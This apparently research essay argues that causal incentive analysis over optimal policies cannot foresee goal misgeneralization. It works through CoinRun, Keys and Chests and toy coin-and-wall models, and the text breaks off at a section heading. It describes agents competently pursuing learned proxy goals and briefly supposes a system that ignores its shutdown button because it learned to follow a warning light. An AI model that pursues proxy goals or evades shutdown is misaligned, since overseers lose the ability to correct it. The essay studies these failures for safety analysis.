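# Why incentive analysis based on optimal policies cannot represent goal misgeneralization

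## What does incentive analysis compute, and what is goal misgeneralization?

Causal incentive analysis is an AI safety method for working out how an agent could benefit from responding to or influencing particular parts of its environment. The analyst draws the environment as a causal graph, adds the utility the agent is tasked with maximizing, and uses both to derive what an optimal agent would do. Analysts can use the method to show, for instance, that the most accurate predictor of students' grades may have to let race affect its predictions, or that a system rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by changing its users' opinions.

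Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure that can occur even when a system is trained on correct feedback. The system performs well in training, but in situations unlike its training it competently pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. For example, a game-playing agent that has always found a coin at the end of the level may run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else.

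Incentive analysis and goal misgeneralization both concern agents that do something their developers did not want, but the analysis cannot be used to foresee the misgeneralization. Its definitions apply only to agents that maximize the utility written into the model, and agents whose goals misgeneralize fail to maximize that utility outside their training.

### A decision inside a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Decision analysts long ago added two kinds of node to such graphs, one for what an agent chooses and one for what it is trying to achieve, and called the result an influence diagram. A *causal influence diagram* (CID) is an influence diagram whose arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment. Arrows into the decision node also show what the agent observes when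 it chooses. Influence diagrams were originally used to help people make good decisions, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to "understand and predict the behaviour of machine learning systems".

In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Mr Jones, who has to decide whether to run his lawn sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, so the graph has arrows from weather to each. Mr Jones has read the forecast and knows whether the newspaper came that morning, so there are arrows from forecast and newspaper to sprinkler. The sprinkler also affects the grass, and Mr Jones wants green grass, so there are arrows from sprinkler to grass and from grass to utility.

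The graph shows only which variables affect which others. Computing anything requires a *structural causal influence model*, which gives every variable except the decision a function that determines its value from the values of its parents in the graph and its own noise term. The noise terms represent whatever the model leaves out. They are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness.

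The numbers in this example are invented. Sun and rain are equally likely. The forecast matches the weather unless its noise term flips it, which happens one time in ten. Whether the newspaper comes is random. The grass is green if the sprinkler runs on a sunny day or stays off on a rainy one, and otherwise it is parched or waterlogged. Utility is 1 if the grass is green and 0 otherwise.

The sprinkler still lacks a function, and a *policy* supplies it. A policy is a rule that takes the agent's observations (and a noise term, if the agent randomizes) and returns a decision. Given a policy π, every variable has a function, so the expected utility E_π[U] is well defined. If Mr Jones sprinkles exactly when the forecast is sunny, he gets green grass nine days in ten, for an expected utility of 0.9. If he always sprinkles, his expected utility is 0.5. An *optimal policy* is any policy that maximizes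 expected utility, and in this model only the first policy is optimal.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Setting the forecast to "rain" changes the report but not the weather. Setting the weather to rain changes the grass and normally the forecast too. The analysis of responses applies these interventions after the agent has chosen its policy, so Mr Jones cannot revise his rule, though the rule may return a different decision because it receives a different input. Since one can hold every noise term fixed while changing a single function, the model also supports counterfactuals, such as what Mr Jones would have done that same morning had the forecast been different.

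### Two incentives, and who has them

The first incentive concerns what the decision depends on. A policy *responds* to a variable X if some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision for some setting ε of the noise terms. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), where D is the decision and D_x is the decision under the intervention. Everitt and colleagues say that X has a *response incentive* "if all optimal policies respond to X". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), one of two preprints that grew into the 2021 paper, gives the same condition with the words "for every optimal policy".

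A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. Mr Jones has one optimal policy, which follows the forecast, so the forecast has a response incentive. The weather has one too, because a change in the weather affects his decision through the forecast. Now suppose that noise flips the forecast half the time, which makes it worthless. Every policy then earns 0.5, so every policy is optimal, including "always sprinkle", which ignores the forecast. The response incentive therefore disappears, even though policies that follow the forecast are also optimal.

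A related, older notion is *value of information*. A variable has it if the agent's maximum expected utility is higher when the agent observes the variable before deciding than when it does not. In the original model, the forecast is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to Mr Jones, and the newspaper is worth nothing.

The second incentive concerns what the agent can usefully influence. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d, and let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else about the decision's effects stayed as the policy has it. Fix a decision context pa, meaning a particular set of observed values. Then there is an *instrumental control incentive* on X in that context if, "for all optimal policies" π,

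E_π[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E_π[U | pa].

The 2020 preprint specifies that d is some alternative decision open to the agent. In their forum post, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the formula by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the first copy can affect utility.

When the forecast promises sun, Mr Jones runs the sprinkler and expects a utility of 0.9. If the grass instead took the state it would have had with the sprinkler off, it would be green only if the forecast were wrong, and his expected utility would fall to 0.1. The two sides of the formula differ, so the grass carries an instrumental control incentive. The weather does not, because the sprinkler does not affect it and the two sides are equal. (Mr Jones would gain from setting the weather if he could, but the literature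 calls that value of control, which is distinct from using the control he has.) Side effects do not count either. If the sprinkler adds to a water bill that is not part of the utility, the optimal policy raises the bill whenever the forecast promises sun, but there is still no instrumental control incentive on it.

### What the graph alone reveals

Developers often know roughly what affects what in a system, but not the exact functions. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues proved graphical criteria, which are rules for checking incentives using only the arrows in the diagram.

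A CID *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two expectations in the formula must be equal. With such a path, one can always build a model that has the incentive. In one such model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility is the last copy. The only optimal policy chooses 1, and giving X the value it would have if the decision were 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

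An agent may observe things that are useless to it, so the rule for responses has to exclude them. It does this using *d-separation*, a test for whether learning one variable could give information about another, given what is already known. The test examines the nodes along each path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point.

- In a chain, such as weather → forecast → sprinkler, information flows until one knows the middle variable. Someone who has read the forecast learns nothing further about Mr Jones's sprinkler by looking at the sky.
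- A fork, such as forecast ← weather → grass, behaves the same way. Along this path the forecast is a clue to the state of the grass, but it is no clue to someone who already knows the weather.
- A collider, such as sprinkler → grass ← weather, behaves in the opposite way. Along this path the sprinkler and the weather are unrelated until one sees the grass (or something the grass affects). A person who sees green grass and a running sprinkler can infer that the day was sunny.

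A set of known variables d-separates two others when it blocks every path between them.

An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from the utility that the decision can affect. The newspaper, for example, is nonrequisite. Conditioning on the sprinkler decision blocks the path newspaper → sprinkler → grass → utility. It also opens the collider in newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass → utility, but conditioning on the forecast blocks that path. The forecast is requisite, because no variable between the ends of the path forecast ← weather → grass → utility is conditioned on.

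The *minimal reduction* of a CID is the graph that remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. A CID admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. The forecast and the weather meet this condition, but the newspaper and the grass do not. The proof of the "only if" direction relies on the requirement that every optimal policy respond to X. There is always an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to the decision, that policy cannot respond to X, so there is no response incentive.

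A CID admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that a criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with the graph, and complete if it rules out everything that the graph alone could rule out. A negative verdict is therefore conclusive, but a positive one shows only that some model with the graph has the incentive. For example, the model with the worthless forecast has the same graph as the model with the good one. That graph admits a response incentive on the forecast, but the model with the worthless forecast has no such incentive. The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

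This is weak, but it is still useful at the design stage. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these, so it is nonrequisite, while the high school is requisite. Because race affects the high school, the graph admits a response incentive on race. Withholding the high school from the predictor removes that incentive.

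The other example is a recommender system that earns utility from clicks. The posts it shows change users' opinions, and opinions change clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The proposed fix is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which removes the path from posts through opinions to utility. This changes the agent's utility, whereas the fix in the first example changes what the agent observes.

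### Where the agent enters

To apply the incentive definitions, an analyst must supply a graph, a function for each variable other than the decision, a distribution over the noise terms, and a utility U. She does not supply a policy, because the definitions use whichever policies score highest on U. When she applies them to a trained neural network, she does not inspect the network's internals or watch it run, and the model has no place for what she would find if she did. Two networks with different architectures, trained by different algorithms in the same environment on the same reward, have the same incentives by definition, even if they behave differently.

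Carey and colleagues present independence from implementation as the attraction of incentive analysis. It allows one to "(imperfectly) predict" what an agent will do by assuming only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. For example, a chess program has an incentive to take its opponent's queen, and we can expect it to try without reading its code. But the formal definitions replace "its goals" with the model's utility node, U. This substitution is harmless for a chess program that searches for winning moves. For a network shaped by training, it requires the extra assumption that the network's goals are U. Being smart does not guarantee this, because an agent can be very good at attaining goals other than U.

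In their forum post, Everitt and colleagues claim only that incentives "capture some key forces that shape agent behaviour", and a footnote lists others: computational constraints, choices of learning algorithm, and the environment interface. They therefore acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the choice of learning algorithm, which greatly affects which goal a network ends up with. The footnote leaves open whether a small repair could bring in the omitted forces or whether the definitions would have to change. The limitations Carey discusses at the end of his thesis are the knowledge needed to apply the concepts, the inability of graphs to express an incentive's strength, and the reliance on counterfactual quantities that no experiment can measure directly. None of these concerns a trained agent whose goal differs from the utility in the model.

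The criteria above cover a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a strategy for a whole task. A video game involves thousands of button presses, for example, yet choosing a strategy for the whole game can be treated as one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that the single-decision setting suffices for this. The number of steps alone therefore does not prevent the criteria from being applied to the experiments that made goal misgeneralization a topic of study.

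### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the reward it collects. The reward is the specified utility, U. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-like games in which software generates each level afresh, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

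Their best-known experiment uses a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably.

Then the experimenters put the coin in a random accessible place and ran the agent in these new levels without further training. It still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it earned little reward. The result held across several random seeds for training. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned something like "move right" when its trainers wanted "move to the coin". They call the trainers' goal the intended objective (the specified utility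 U) and the agent's apparent goal the behavioral objective (the learned goal Ũ). "Move right" is a proxy goal, one that favoured the same behaviour as U throughout training.

The reward was correct in both training and testing, with 10 for the coin and 0 for reaching the wall. But in the training levels, an agent that headed for the right-hand end behaved the same way as one that headed for the coin, and received the same reward.

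The agent's goal has to be inferred from its behaviour, and more than one description can fit. For instance, the agent might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left. Langosco and colleagues ran additional experiments that favoured moving right over moving to the wall, though they also remark that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. The agents also did not ignore the coin completely. Any policy that runs through a level will sometimes hit a randomly placed coin by accident, so the experimenters computed how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. The learned goal was therefore perhaps close to "move right", with a little interest in coins. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test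 levels.

### Competent at something else

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Most ways of failing a new test are different. For example, the agent may walk into an enemy or get stuck behind a box, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues count this as a failure of *capability* and tracked it separately. They regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent poses only the risk of accidents, while an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

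An experiment with both kinds of failure in the same agent shows the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order is random, and the agent does not know it at the start. The agent gets positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting an incorrect one, and it can see the reward it has received so far. During training, the world often contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent received no reward for following the bot, although an auxiliary part of its training had it predict where the bot was. It learned to follow the bot anyway, and to remember the order after the bot had dropped out. This was a sensible way to earn reward because the agent did not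 have to explore.

At test time, the experimenters tried two changes. In one, they flipped the agent's visual input upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. In the other, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next, while its reward fell further below zero. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so the agent's competence made the outcome much worse.

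Unlike the CoinRun agent, the agent in the anti-expert case had its past reward among its observations, so it could detect that things were going badly and in principle could have stopped following and started to explore. The failure was also unplanned. CoinRun's experimenters put the coin at the end of every training level to see what would happen, whereas Shah and colleagues found the anti-expert case "in the wild", in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. This makes the case somewhat better evidence that goal misgeneralization can arise unprompted. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to display goal misgeneralization and so reveal little about how often it occurs.

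They also define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if one could quickly tune it to do the task well there, for instance by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it on a small amount of data. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in that setting if one can view what it does without any tuning as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional, and "quickly" is imprecise. The definition does not require that the model represent a goal internally or desire anything. On this view, a learned goal is a good description of what the model does, and several descriptions may fit equally well.

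The definition is about behaviour, so it also applies outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic. Each example had an expression with exactly two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking the user at least one question first, and so were all ten examples.

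Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with *specification gaming*, in which the feedback rewards something undesirable. Carey cites the racing game Coast Runners, where an agent learned to raise its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of completing the course. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by their training signals. The signal is incorrect in specification gaming but merely underspecified in goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is right but more than one goal fits it. Studying optimal policies is well suited to a fault like the one in Coast Runners, because circling for power-ups is the sort of behavior that maximizing the score would produce. In CoinRun, however, the score was sound, and a policy that maximizes it in the test levels gets the coin.

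## What do the incentive criteria say about an agent that learned the wrong goal?

A CoinRun level involves too many pixels and button presses to analyse by hand. A game with three positions and one decision reproduces the failure and has few enough policies to count.

### The coin and the wall

Suppose a level has three positions: left, middle and right. A layout variable L takes each of these values with probability 1/3 and sets both the position G of a coin and the position W of a wall. The agent sees the coin and the wall, then picks a position D. The specified utility U is 1 if D = G and 0 otherwise. The causal influence diagram therefore has arrows from L to G and W, from G and W to D, and from G and D to U. It has no arrow from W to U, because the developers do not care about the wall.

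In the training model, G = W = L, so the coin is always next to the wall. In the deployment model, G and W are independent and uniform. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent this kind of distribution shift as an intervention that gives some variables new conditional distributions. In one of their examples, a system that answers questions about weather reports starts to receive reports from hotter countries, which raises the average temperature but doesn't change the causal structure. In the coin game, the intervention replaces the functions for G and W with functions that ignore L and return a random position. The graph and the utility stay the same, and the agent keeps the policy it learned because it isn't trained further.

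The wall plays the part of the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. (The real agents seem to have learned a direction, but a visible object makes for a smaller model.)

A deterministic policy picks a position for each of the nine combinations of G and W, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 such policies. Only three of the nine combinations occur in training: both objects on the left, both in the middle, or both on the right. A policy is optimal in training if and only if it goes to the shared position in those three. The six combinations where G and W differ have probability zero, so a policy can do anything there without affecting its expected utility. That leaves 3^6 = 729 optimal deterministic policies.

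One policy follows the coin (D = G) and another follows the wall (D = W). A third goes to the shared position when the coin and the wall are together, and to the empty position when they are apart. All three earn 1 in training. Friedl and colleagues describe a training objective as a function that "constrains which decisions for the system are optimal". In this model, U fixes the decision in three contexts and does not constrain it in the other six.

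### What every optimal policy responds to in training

L has a response incentive because changing L changes the decision under every optimal policy, as the definition requires. In a level where L is left, an agent following any optimal policy goes left. The intervention do(L = right) moves both the coin and the wall to the right. This context occurs in training, so the agent then goes right under every optimal policy.

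G has no response incentive. The intervention do(G = right) moves the coin but leaves the wall on the left, so an agent that follows the wall still goes left. The same holds for any starting position of the coin and any intervention on G. Following the wall is optimal in training, so not every optimal policy responds to G. W has no response incentive either, because following the coin is also optimal and ignores the wall.

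Each of these two incentives fails because of a single policy. To ignore the coin completely, a training-optimal policy must go to the wall in all nine contexts, and only one of the 729 does so. The other 728 respond to G. Similarly, all of the 729 except the policy that follows the coin respond to W.

Every optimal policy therefore responds to the layout L, which the agent doesn't observe, but neither of the two variables it does observe, G and W, has a response incentive. These results are consistent because L affects the decision only through G and W, so an optimal policy has to use at least one of them but can use either.

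Value of information gives a similar result. If the developers hide either the wall or the coin, the agent can still earn a utility of 1 by following the other. Each observation therefore has zero value to an agent that has the other, even though hiding both would reduce the best attainable utility from 1 to 1/3.

### No incentive to respond, but a response anyway

One might suspect that the verdict on W comes from the peculiar ties in the training model. The graphical criterion shows that it is more general. Four paths connect W to U, and conditioning on G and D blocks all of them:

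- W → D → U is a chain through D, so conditioning on D blocks it.
- W ← L → G → U passes through G on the way to U, so conditioning on G blocks it.
- W → D ← G → U has a collider at D, which conditioning on D opens, but conditioning on G still blocks the path.
- W ← L → G → D → U passes through both G and D, and conditioning on either would be enough.

The wall W is therefore nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction removes the arrow from W to D. This leaves no directed path from W to D, so no model with this graph has a response incentive on W, whatever its functions and probabilities. The paths G → D and L → G → D remain, so the graph admits response incentives on the coin and the layout. The training model has the response incentive on the layout, and the deployment model has the one on the coin.

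It is correct that W has no response incentive, since an agent that can see the coin never needs the wall. But an agent that follows the wall always responds to W, and its policy is also optimal in training. The absence of a response incentive means only that at least one optimal policy does not respond to W, so the trained agent may still respond to it.

The fairness claims in the original papers are carefully worded. Carey and colleagues consider a system that predicts a driver's accident risk from marital status and home address, where marital status is nonrequisite. They conclude that "an optimal predictor can be blind to marital status". "Can be" is accurate because, by their theorem, a protected attribute lacks a response incentive exactly when some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it, meaning that changing the attribute would not change the policy's decisions.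 Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their grade predictor could treat applicants unfairly because of gender, but has no incentive to.

Everitt and colleagues are less precise in the later forum post, where they say that Mr Jones's decision "will not respond to changes to the newspaper as it's a nonrequisite observation". This is true if he is optimal and the forecast is right nine times in ten, because then each combination of forecast and newspaper has only one best decision. But it does not follow from the newspaper being nonrequisite. If the forecast is worthless, the newspaper is still nonrequisite, yet sprinkling whenever the newspaper arrives is as good as any other policy.

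Carey and colleagues also warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable is practically meaningful only if no variables act as "proxies" for one another. Their warning is about control incentives, where pursuing one variable may lead to the same decisions as pursuing another, but it also applies to the coin and the wall, which are perfect proxies for each other in training. It gives developers a reason to distrust the negative verdict on W, but no way to determine which of the two variables their agent follows. In the forum post, Everitt and colleagues list a related open question, which is when a system has an incentive to use one observation as a proxy for another.

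The developers can easily fix the problem in this game by hiding the wall from the agent. The agent then cannot follow the wall, and it loses nothing under U. This is the same kind of change as withholding the high school from the grade predictor. In the school example, though, the analysis found an incentive that the developers wanted to remove. Here it finds no incentive on the wall, so developers who rely on the analysis have no reason to hide the wall.

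### After the coin moves

In the deployment model, each of the nine contexts has probability 1/9, and going to the coin is the only best decision in every context, so following the coin is the only optimal policy. It earns 1. An agent that follows the wall gets the coin only when the coin and wall are together, so it earns 1/3. The policy that goes to the third position whenever the coin and wall differ also earns 1/3. The wall-following agent's learned goal, Ũ, is 1 if D = W and 0 otherwise, and we can also score all three policies on it.

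| Policy | U in training | U in deployment | Regret in deployment | Ũ in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Follow the wall | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Third position when they differ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Incentive analysis misses the wall-following agent for a different reason in each model. In the training model, the agent's policy is one of several optimal policies, and the definitions do not distinguish between them. In the deployment model, the agent's policy is suboptimal, so the definitions, which quantify only over optimal policies, do not apply to it.

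Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming by the agent's poor score on the training reward, so the suboptimality is not specific to this game.

The deployment model also produces the opposite error to the one about the wall. It gives the coin a response incentive, but the wall-following agent does not respond to the coin. This matters when incentive analysis is used for reassurance. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. If the deployment model has that incentive, every policy that is optimal there responds to the button. But if a warning light always came on in training when someone pressed the button, the system may have learned to respond to the light instead, and it may ignore the button when the light is broken.

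The wall-following agent is suboptimal in deployment, so it has positive *regret*, which is the difference between the expected utility of an optimal policy and that of the agent's policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues require a misgeneralizing policy to receive low reward but never formally define "low", and that later work on the problem uses regret as its performance metric. Regret makes "low" precise, but it does not distinguish the agent that follows the wall from the one that goes to the third position, since both have a regret of 2/3.

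Many policies share this regret. A training-optimal policy has it if it avoids the coin in all six contexts where the coin and the wall differ. There are two ways to avoid the coin in each context, so 2^6 = 64 of the 729 policies do this, and only one of them follows the wall. An agent that ignores what it sees and picks a position at random also has the same regret. Comparing the wall-following agent with a random one, as Shah and colleagues did in some of their experiments, would therefore not reveal its competence here.

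The wall-following agent differs from the other 63 because it earns 1 under Ũ. The agent that goes to the third position earns only 1/3 under Ũ, just as it does under U. Regret with respect to U cannot distinguish competent pursuit of a proxy goal from failure to pursue anything useful. We can call the wall-following agent competent only if we score it on a second utility, and the incentive definitions contain only one.

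### Same model, same verdict

The same argument applies to any structural causal influence model M, including its utility U. Let Π*(M) be the set of policies that are optimal in M. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are conditions that every policy in Π*(M) must meet, so they depend only on M. Value of information and value of control compare maximum expected utilities, which also depend only on M. The graphical criteria use only the graph of M. None of these definitions refers to the policy that training produced.

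Suppose two agents train in the coin-and-wall model and both reach an expected utility of 1. One has learned to follow the coin and the other to follow the wall. Only the second agent's goal will misgeneralize in deployment. But every incentive criterion gives the same result for both agents, because it depends only on the model M, which they share. Applying the criteria to the deployment model doesn't distinguish the agents, because they share that model too. Combining several criteria doesn't help either, because the combined result still depends only on M.

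A numerical measure of an incentive's strength would be useful for other purposes, but if computed from M, it would be the same for both agents. A more detailed model of the environment would not distinguish them either, because even a perfect simulation of the game does not include what an agent has learned to do in it.

One could weaken the definition so that it flags a variable if *some* optimal policy responds to it. This version would flag the wall in the training model, which is an improvement if the aim is to warn developers about possible responses. But it would give the same warning about the agent that follows the coin. It would also fail to flag the wall in the deployment model, where following the wall does harm, because the only optimal policy there follows the coin.

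Carey and colleagues count it as a virtue of incentive analysis that developers can ask whether "a whole training regime" is likely to produce unfair models, instead of evaluating trained models one by one. This is a reasonable defence of an analysis that doesn't distinguish individual agents when the answer to the question of interest is the same for all of a regime's optimal policies. All 729 policies respond to the layout, for example, so the verdict on L applies to the whole regime. But the policies differ in how they treat the wall. To judge the regime on this point, developers would need to know how likely training is to produce an agent that follows the wall, and the analysis assigns no probabilities to the members of Π*(M).

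Counting policies does not give us those probabilities. Only one of the 729 policies follows the wall, but its probability is not necessarily 1 in 729, because training does not pick among optimal policies with equal probability. If it did, Langosco and colleagues probably would not have seen their CoinRun agents run to the end of the level across different random seeds.

The argument applies to more than causal influence diagrams. Any method whose only inputs are an environment and a specified utility will give the same result for the two agents. Telling them apart requires information about the agents themselves or how they were trained.

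The argument relies on both agents being exactly optimal in training. If the coin and the wall were apart in even a few training levels, an agent that followed the wall would lose some utility, and whether training would then eliminate this behavior depends on how close to optimal the trained policy is.

### When a means becomes an end

In the coin game, the decision affects neither the coin nor the wall, so the game is of little use for studying instrumental control incentives. *Keys and Chests*, another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, is better suited to this. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. It opens any chest it reaches while holding a key, which uses up one key. The agent receives reward for each chest it opens and none for collecting keys.

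The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless. The trained agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. These detours could only lower its return, because training counted later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The game displays the inventory in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown there, leaving the remaining chests closed.

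Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They contrast this with their other experiments, in which the proxy and the intended goal were perfectly correlated during training. In this game, keys are for opening chests, but the agent acts as though they were valuable in themselves.

A toy version shows what the control criterion makes of this. The agent sees how many keys and chests there are, decides how many keys to collect, and then opens as many chests as it can. Each chest is worth 1, and each key costs 0.1 for the time it takes to fetch, so

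U = min(keys, chests) − 0.1 × keys,

where "keys" means the number collected.

The training level has 3 keys and 6 chests. Each key opens a chest and adds 0.9 to utility, so taking all three keys is optimal and gives a utility of 2.7. The deployment level has 6 keys and 3 chests. Taking three keys again gives 2.7, but each further key opens nothing and lowers utility by 0.1, so taking all six gives 2.4. An agent that has learned to take every key is optimal in training and has a regret of 0.3 in deployment.

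In the training level, the optimal policy takes three keys and earns a utility of 2.7. If the number of keys were instead what it would have been had the agent taken none, utility would be 0. Because these utilities differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the number of keys. The same is true in the deployment level, where the optimal policy also takes three keys and earns 2.7, and having no keys would reduce utility to 0.

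Both verdicts are correct, since an agent that wants to open chests needs to control how many keys it has. But they do not show whether the agent will stop at three keys or take all six in the deployment level. The definition covers only policies that stop at three, because only those are optimal. It also requires only that the two utilities differ, in either direction. The number of keys the agent would have after taking all six therefore also satisfies the inequality, since 2.4 is not 2.7, even though the extra keys do harm in that case.

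Despite the word "instrumental", the criterion does not distinguish means from ends. In the forum post, Everitt and colleagues say that a variable may sit on a directed path from the decision to utility "or at the end of" one. If utility were the number of keys collected, keys would still have an instrumental control incentive. The criterion therefore gives the same result whether an agent wants keys to open chests or for their own sake, so it cannot show that a means has become an end.

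The situation is different when the confusion of means and ends is in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that people specify or that a system learns from human choices. Such functions often reward useful intermediate steps as well as the final goal. In the paper's main example, an agent can be in a common state, at an instrumental goal or at a terminal goal, with true rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M respectively. The agent has to pass through the instrumental goal to reach the terminal one. It then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on.

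Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. An agent that always tries to move on earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly assigns 5 to the instrumental goal. Under this faulty reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1.03. The optimal policy for the faulty reward is therefore to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder instead of getting the key that would complete the level.

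An analyst who puts a faulty reward in the utility node and computes the optimal policy will find the behaviour that reward produces, because the mistake is part of the model. In Keys and Chests, the reward was correct but the agent learned to value keys anyway, so the same analysis would not reveal the problem.

### What every optimal agent must do

The incentive criteria remain correct about agents that are exactly optimal for U in the model under analysis. Real agents may not be exactly optimal even in training because, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes, training has only finite optimization power. Some of the criteria's conclusions hold whatever goal an optimal agent has learned. In the coin game's training model, any agent that earns the maximum must change its position when the layout changes, whether it follows the coin or the wall.

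Developers can test an agent against the criteria's results for deployment. The deployment model has a response incentive on the coin, so if developers move only the coin in various levels and the agent never changes its decision, it is certainly not optimal for U, though the test doesn't show why. A changed decision doesn't show that the agent is optimal, because an agent that goes to the third position also changes its decision when the coin moves. Similarly, in the toy version of Keys and Chests, an agent that takes a fourth key when there are only three chests is not optimal, but this doesn't show whether its goal is to collect keys or it has miscounted the chests.

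## Does it help to change whose utility is being maximized?

The incentive definitions do not apply to the wall-following agent in deployment because they cover only policies that maximize U, and this agent maximizes something else. One natural fix is to keep the definitions but put the agent's learned goal Ũ in the utility node. Another is to keep U but treat the training process, instead of the trained agent, as the maximizer.

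### Putting the learned goal in the utility node

The wall-following agent's learned goal Ũ depends on the wall, not the coin, so we redraw the coin diagram with arrows into the utility node from W and D but not from G. The rest of the diagram stays the same.

In each of the deployment model's nine contexts, going to the wall is the single best decision for Ũ, so following the wall is the only optimal policy. W has a response incentive because moving the wall changes that policy's decision, and G has none because moving the coin does not. Both results are true of this agent, whereas putting U in the utility node gave the opposite results, which were false of it.

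The graphical criterion changes in the same way. Conditioning on W and D blocks every path from the coin to Ũ, so the coin is nonrequisite, and no model with this graph has a response incentive on the coin. The value of information changes too. In deployment, seeing the wall raises the agent's best attainable Ũ from 1/3 to 1, while seeing the coin adds nothing.

Substituting Ũ for U helps only where the two differ. In the training model, they are equal in all three contexts that occur, so the same 729 deterministic policies are optimal for both, and neither the coin nor the wall has a response incentive. An analyst who knows Ũ still needs a model of deployment to foresee the failure.

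Knowing Ũ also lets the analyst work out value of control, that is, which variables the agent would gain from setting. Suppose the agent in the toy version of Keys and Chests has learned to maximize the number of keys it collects, and the deployment level has 6 keys and 3 chests. An agent that maximized U would gain from extra chests, since with six chests it could use all six keys and earn 5.4 instead of 2.7. It would gain nothing from extra keys, because it already has more than it can use. The key collector would gain from extra keys but not from extra chests. It also has no instrumental control incentive on the number of chests opened, because no path leads from that variable to its utility.

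These are useful predictions about an agent with the wrong goal, and they need no new mathematics because the theorems hold for any utility, whether or not the developers wrote it. But the theorems assume that the agent is optimal for that utility in the model under analysis, which is true of the toy agents and at best roughly true of a real network.

### Every policy is optimal for something

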